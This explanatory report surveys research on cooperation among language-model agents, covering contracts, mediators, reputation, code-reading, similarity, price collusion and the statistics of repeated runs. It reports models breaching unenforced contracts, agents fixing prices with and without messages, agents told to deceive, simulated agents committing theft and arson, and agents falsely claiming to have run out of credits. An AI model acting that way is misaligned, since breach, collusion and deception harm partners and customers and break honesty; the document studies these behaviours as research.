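In CoopEval, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time without a mechanism, whether or not it used reasoning. Contracts worked best on average. They had helped least in GT-HarmBench, but GT-HarmBench only described a contract, whereas CoopEval's contracts change the payoffs.

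Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In the public goods game, one agent's refusal to delegate can stop the mediator from cooperating on behalf of the other two, which may explain the low score there.

The ranking was different in a stag hunt, which the researchers included for comparison. Agents averaged 4.9 to 5.0 points with the two kinds of reputation, 4.3 with contracts and 3.7 with no mechanism. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the agents needed only a reason to expect each other to do it, and contracts may have complicated the game unnecessarily for the weaker models.

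Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that CoopEval compares particular implementations. Its reputation systems, for example, gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret a record, and a version with a shared rule for doing so might do better.

### Why cooperation weakened when partners changed

Agents achieved 59% of the possible gain when they interacted repeatedly with the same partner. When partners changed, the figure fell to 32% with direct records and to 23% with the fuller records that the theorem relies on.

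With changing partners, the agents cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against an agent that had just defected. In the direct-record version, this retaliation looks like an unprovoked defection to the next partner, so one defector can damage the records of agents that were only retaliating against it. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, models other than Gemini defected or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds.

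Uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under the other mechanisms. More information seems to have made the problem harder. A longer expected future did not help either, although it should make a good record more valuable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with direct records, the average fell from 1.54 points at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9. With a fixed partner, it stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 across the same range. The agents therefore did not respond to δ as the equilibrium argument assumes.

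### When selection favours cooperation

Users may switch to whichever agents earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that began with equal shares of the six models, repeatedly increasing the share of those with above-average payoffs. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared, and the average score fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average score rose to between 99% and 100%.

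The direction changes because the mechanisms change which agents earn the most. With the mediator described above, an agent that defects against a delegating partner gets 1 point, while two agents that delegate get 2 each. Models that failed to delegate therefore declined relative to those that did. Selection can also remove agents that did well only because their opponents were weak. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B went from the second-highest payoff at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

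With repetition, the result depends on the starting population. At δ = 0.8, two agents that retaliate permanently earn 10 points each, and two that always defect earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 7 and the retaliator 4. If a share x of the population retaliates, the average payoffs are:

Retaliators: 10x + 4(1 − x)

Defectors: 7x + 5(1 − x)

Retaliators earn more only when their share, x, is above 1/4. If they start below that, selection for individual payoff eliminates them. CoopEval began with enough conditional cooperators for cooperation to spread, but a different mix of agents might not have enough.

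### What if nobody enforces the contract?

In CoopEval, the software makes every payment a contract requires. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when nothing enforces an agreement. A customer and a supplier, such as a caterer, agree to alternate payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on 180 contracts, with a scripted partner that complied until the model broke the contract.

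The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. It earned 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a scripted customer that complied. The supplier can no longer retaliate once it has delivered everything, which is the last-round problem from the discussion of repetition.

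Breaches were no rarer when contracts were easier to fulfil. Telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with each other repeatedly, lowered the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These instructions also lowered the models' earnings, so a user who cared only about profit would have a reason to omit them.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) directly compared promises with enforced contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One copy starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. The six models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama and two of Qwen3, all older models.

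Without contracts, agents broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's later move. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Contracts enforced automatically by software raised the joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with these contracts and in 61% without any.

With contracts in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted at each turn, that figure fell to 46%. The agents promised each other about as much help as in the automatic contracts, which in both cases was usually slightly too little to reach the goal. But under the ordinary-language contracts they made fewer additional trades, often explaining that the contract already covered what they needed. Enforcing these contracts therefore did not make up for the help they left out.

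On some boards, one agent could finish alone while the other needed help. Automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% on these boards but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. A self-interested stronger agent would have had little reason to sign. The CoopEval theorem applies only to outcomes that every player prefers, and the models rarely found such an outcome here.

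### Mistaken records and unreliable mediators

The mechanisms also require accurate information about what agents did. Suppose that, in each round of the repeated game, there is a probability q that the record wrongly shows a defection. Permanent retaliation then sustains cooperation only if:

δ(1 − q) ≥ 1/2

With δ = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the left side is 0.72, so cooperation is still stable. But the chance of ten rounds without an error is only 35%, so about two thirds of the pairs still playing by then would be defecting because of a mistake. The errors therefore harm welfare more than stability. A more forgiving strategy would lose less welfare to mistakes, but it would also deter deliberate defection less.

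Contracts have a similar problem when one side cannot see why the other fell short. In the catering experiment, only the supplier saw its stock, its costs and how much food had spoiled. When the three models negotiated their own contracts, 15% of the agreements left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. In one environment with high uncertainty, only three of the nine model pairings reached agreements that benefited both sides on average.

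A mediator has to follow its published plan, and in CoopEval it always did. If it instead mistakenly cooperates for a lone delegator with probability e, a delegator facing a defector gets an average of 1 − e points instead of 1, so delegating is no longer completely safe. The defector gets an average of 1 + 2e, which is less than the 2 points it would get by delegating as long as e is below 1/2. Mutual delegation can therefore remain stable with a fairly unreliable mediator, but an agent has a reason to refuse if it doubts that its partner will delegate.

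### Agents that read each other's code

If agents can read each other's programs before playing, cooperation can be stable even in a single round. For example, a program can cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both agents submit this program, they get 2 points each, and an agent that switches to any other program gets at most 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own program. This program is fragile, because it would defect against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. To cooperate with programs written differently from their own, agents need to predict what unfamiliar code will do.

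Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

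The researchers then had copies of Kimi-K2, which has also since been replaced, write programs to play each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where useful. First-round programs examined their opponent's code the most, and later programs relied more on the history of play.

In a simulation of selection like CoopEval's, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both types. Letting agents read each other's code thus made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends the approach to a foraging task. Rival companies,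 however, may be unwilling to reveal their agents' code.

### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Agents might also cooperate because they expect to reason alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* models this with b, the probability that a partner would change its action if the agent changed its own. If both agents are defecting, one that switches to cooperation gets 2b on average instead of 1. If both are cooperating, one that switches to defection gets b + 3(1 − b) on average instead of 2. Cooperation is better in both cases when b is above 1/2.

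This agrees with the 3/4 threshold for matching choices in an earlier section, because a partner that copies the agent half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match it three-quarters of the time. As before, the argument works only for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's.

The researchers told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change came at or below about 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

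The models mostly ignored where the similarity score came from. Of the five models in a follow-up test, only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B identified a score based on dice rolls or coin tosses as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. Someone could therefore exploit these agents by giving them a false score.

When the researchers calculated scores from the models' actual answers, the result depended on which questions the models had answered. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to 73% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while scores based on difficult exam questions led to only 2%. The paper ranks the moral-dilemma scores above mediation, but it compares them with CoopEval's average over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all did better than 73%.

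Similar agents can also fail together. In one of Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, the agents could talk to each other and all adopted the same strategy. They then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

All these mechanisms can also support price-fixing, the example of collusion from the first section. Mutual cooperation raises the two sellers' combined profit from 2 to 4, but total welfare falls if their customers lose more than 2 points. A contract that penalises undercutting would make price-fixing more stable.

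Repetition alone can be enough. Suppose n sellers with equal costs charge a high price and divide a profit of M equally each round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if:

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each seller's share is smaller while the gain from undercutting is the same.

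Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how far the prices were above cost. Anthropic did not report the prices, the models or the number of games, so the experiment does not show how often such collusion occurs or how much it costs customers.

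Other studies support the claim that collusion does not require messages. A 2020 study, described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), found that simple Q-learning agents could learn to charge more than the competitive price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes language-model firms that divided up markets without communicating directly. It also notes that the stability of collusion among learning agents depends on timing and on what the agents can observe. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents have colluded under a range of prompts, but real sellers differ from each other more than the agents in most experiments do.

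A ban on private messages would therefore not reliably prevent collusion. Hiding prices from competitors would make undercutting harder to detect and punish, but customers need to see those prices to find the cheapest seller.

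## How reliably does a good outcome recur from run to run?

Contracts, mediators and repeated play can make a good outcome stable, but agents may still reach it in some runs and miss it in others. An average over runs can hide this variation. A team of agents that completes 50% of its tasks in every run has the same average as one that completes all of them in half its runs and none in the rest.

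Which team is better depends on how many attempts the user gets. Someone who can run a team five times and keep the best result is better off with the second team, which has a 97% chance of producing at least one perfect result in five attempts. A hospital that uses agents to schedule its patients gets only one attempt per day and may prefer the first team, which never fails completely.

### Measuring reliability

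The success rate is the share of runs that reach a good outcome, so it depends on what counts as good. If a good run must complete at least 40% of the tasks, the first team succeeds every time and the second succeeds half the time. If it must complete at least 60%, the first team never succeeds.

Spread is how much the results differ between runs. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is zero for the first team and 50 percentage points for the second.

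The worst case is the lowest result across all runs. It tends to fall as researchers add runs, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare failure. A failure that happens in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in the first 20.

Time to settlement is how long a run takes to reach its final outcome. Some runs never settle, and an average that leaves them out makes a slow set-up look fast. In the backend conflict that Anthropic staged, for example, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of runs unresolved. The median time over all runs avoids this problem if more than half of them settle.

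### How many runs does a claim need?

Suppose that every run of an experiment succeeds. If the true success rate were L, then n runs would all succeed with probability Lⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

L = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

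A single success is weak evidence of how often a set-up works. Even after five successes in a row, the true success rate could be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that a set-up works at least 95% of the time, researchers need 59 runs without a failure.

When some runs fail, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates. If p is the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

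[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For Mythos 5's truce rate of 98%, or about 118 of 120 runs, the interval is 94% to 99.5%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an upper limit above 100%. Both formulas, like the table, assume that the runs are independent and that the set-up, including the prompt wording and the model, stays the same.

Comparing two set-ups takes more runs than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 95%, researchers need about 75 runs of each. With five runs per condition, as in the Energy Society, they can detect only large effects.

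With five runs per condition, even a complete separation between conditions can fail to reach statistical significance. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared groups of agents with and without governance rules, using five seeds for each. On measures such as fairness, every governed run scored higher than every unconstrained one. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the scores completely, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Correcting for the study's 15 comparisons raises this to 0.12, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. No result from five seeds per condition could have passed that test, but the same separation with six would have given a corrected p-value of 0.03.

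Fewer runs are enough to estimate average behaviour in a simple game. Kumar and colleagues simulated each of their economic games 50 times per model and found that about 20 simulations gave accurate estimates, with the benefit of adding more shrinking after the first 10 to 20. Experiments with more variable outcomes need more runs for the same precision, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the all-or-nothing team, 20 runs would still leave a standard error of 11 percentage points.

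Longer simulations can vary more from run to run, since each agent responds to what the others did earlier. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) therefore treats this variation as part of the result. It ran a 30-day simulation of an online technology forum 30 times, with the same settings but different random seeds.

### Populations that cooperated in some runs

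*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) shows how the result can vary from one run to the next. In its experiment, 12 copies of a model play a donor game. In each round, the agents form random pairs, one agent in each pair gives up some of its points, and its partner receives twice that amount. The same two agents never meet again, so a donor can only consult a short record of what its partner and earlier donors gave.

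After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each of the three models tested, all long since replaced by newer ones, had five runs of ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents in later generations ended up richer on average, which means they were donating more. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little or no lasting improvement, and GPT-4o's results declined slightly in all five runs.

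The Claude average combined three populations that built up cooperation with two that did not. The paper says that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but with three successes in five runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 23% to 88%. Several Gemini populations improved for a few generations before cooperation collapsed, so they could have counted as successes in a shorter experiment.

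Vallinder and Hughes hypothesise that a population needs to start above some threshold of generosity to succeed. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its points on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This is weak evidence, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would be the three most generous ones one time in ten. More runs could have tested the hypothesis, although each Claude run cost about $10.

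Even if cooperation had grown in every run, the cause would be unclear. Generous agents may do better and pass on their strategies (selection), or Claude may tend to write more generous strategies whenever it revises old ones, regardless of which agents survived (mutation bias). Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they had not ruled out mutation bias, and Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues make the same criticism in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026).

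Mutation bias pushes every run of an experiment in the same direction, so repeating the experiment does not remove it. Repetition does average out random drift, meaning luck in which strategies appear and survive, because drift pushes different runs in different directions. To measure mutation bias, researchers need a control condition in which survival does not depend on success.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market in which 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one with a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. With fines for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control that removed agents at random, it rose about half as much, from 38% to 67%.

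The rise in the control was not statistically significant with ten runs, but rewriting the prompts may have caused much of the improvement. Selection also mattered, since the market's final accuracy was significantly higher than the control's. The agents in this market never had to cooperate, so the experiment does not show what caused the results in the donor game.

### Five simulated worlds

Long simulations are expensive to repeat, and their results can look dramatic. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources. The agents needed energy to stay alive, could vote on proposals, and had tools for forbidden acts such as theft and arson. Only the models differed between towns, and newer models have since replaced all four.

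| Models | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents passed many proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | Crimes levelled off after seven agents died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents died after about 4 days |

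The crime counts come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that it followed the same general course each time, although the numbers varied. They publish one "representative" run per configuration and don't say how many runs they did or how much the results varied. If "several" meant three, and the Grok agents died out in all three runs, the lower bound on their extinction rate would be 37%.

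A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the choice of model caused a difference between two towns. If all five towns had used the same model, and its agents all survived in half of its runs and all died in the other half, there would still be a 94% chance of seeing both outcomes among the five towns. Akkil and colleagues report consistent results across repeats, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the differences, but readers cannot check that consistency without the other runs. The paper makes no statistical claims about how the models rank.

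The comparison between the mixed town and the others is weaker still. Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, adopted intimidation and theft when they lived among other models. In the paper's breakdown, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. This larger change also comes from one published run of each town, and the Grok town lasted only four days.

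Whether a run counts as good also depends on what the researchers measure. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had run out of credits when the records showed it still had some.

### When copies succeed and fail together

Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. At Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents gave their copies of the code the same name, and agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at once.

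Such similarity changes how failures are distributed, even if it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose each of ten agents defects in 10% of runs:

| | Agents choose independently | Agents always choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Average share that defects | 10% | 10% |
| Runs in which nobody defects | 35% | 90% |
| Runs in which everyone defects | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The similar agents look more dependable in most runs, and a researcher who ran the experiment 12 times would have a 28% chance of seeing no defection. When defection does happen, no agent is left cooperating to limit the damage.

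Similarity among agents can help or hurt, depending on the task. If one defector can ruin the result for everyone, the similar agents succeed in 90% of runs and the independent ones in 35%. But suppose the ten agents are checking a program for a serious flaw, and each overlooks it 10% of the time. Independent agents will almost never all miss it, while agents that think alike will all miss it as often as a single agent would.

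Researchers can also mistake a large number of agents for a large amount of evidence. If the results of n agents in a run have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent agents:

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Thirty agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent agents. Pilgrim and colleagues had 5,000 answers in each condition but based their main tests on the ten runs. In one of their markets, which charged agents for every token they generated, all the final agents descended from one original agent in eight of ten runs, so their answers were far from independent.

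Consistent success among copies also does not show that the agents are responding sensibly to their situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of six agents. Each agent starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, all agents keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everything they have left with probability p.

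If every agent gives 2 units per round, the group reaches the target exactly and each agent keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. This is more than 20 when p is below 1/2. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five gave roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Their behaviour was repeatable, but wasteful at low risk. When the risk is 10%, it leaves an agent with about 20 units, compared with an average of 36 if nobody had contributed.

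This habit can also fail with unfamiliar partners, the problem that cross-play measures. If six agents each plan to give exactly 20 units and one stops contributing in the last round, the pool ends at 118 instead of the required 120, and everyone's savings are at risk. In mixed groups, a single agent often caused this kind of failure. Groups that had given more than they needed to could still reach the target.

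### When matched seeds help

Researchers can get more from a limited number of runs by testing two set-ups on the same random seeds. Both then face the same chance events, and the comparison uses the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs:

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two set-ups, and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same seed. If the standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.9, matching cuts the variance to a tenth, so 22 matched pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 220 unmatched ones. Matching has no effect on precision if ρ is zero and reduces it if ρ is negative.

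Sharma applied this to a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. He trained it with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds for each. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government's goal combined growth and equality, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with matching and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Both intervals come from the same runs, but only the matched one excludes zero.

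Matching worked well because the seed controlled nearly all the randomness in the simulation. In experiments with language models, a seed may control only the environment, while the model still chooses its words at random. According to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), even when the model is set to always pick the most probable next token, its output can depend on which other requests the computer processes in the same batch, because of rounding in low-precision arithmetic.

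Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, shows how large the remaining variation can be. Four agents each run one company in a supply chain, from a retailer through a distributor and a factory to a supplier. The seed fixes customer demand. For each company, Amar divides the variance of its orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio of 1 means that the orders vary as much as demand does. These are the ratios for GPT-6 Luna in games where a fire stops the supplier's production, played twice with the same seeds and prompts:

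| Seed | Retailer, first run | Retailer, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer faces customer demand directly, and its three seeds rank in the same order by ratio in both runs. At the supplier, the seed with the highest ratio in the first run has the lowest in the second, and seed 1's ratio is 17 times its first-run value. The agents tend to order nothing for a while and then place a large order, which becomes the next company's demand, so small differences in early decisions grow along the chain. Matched seeds could make a comparison between retailers more precise, but they would help little in comparing suppliers.

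With only three seeds, this variation changed a conclusion. In the first set of games, the factory's ratio was 64 without the fire and 60 with it. In the second set, the fire appeared to raise the ratio from 17 to 99.

Technical faults also distorted some of the first results. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded an order of zero, as if the agent had chosen to buy nothing. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's, but in none of the games in the table. Amar now records failed calls separately from decisions.

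Using several seeds does not guarantee independent results either. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge, ran each combination of three models and four topics with three seeds. It treats the 36 cases as separate observations but says its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because the seeds are not independent.

Some of Amar's findings did recur in the rerun. In both sets of games, orders at every company varied more under GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek than under a rule of ordering exactly what the customer had ordered. DeepSeek also did worse at every company than a textbook ordering rule, with and without the fire.
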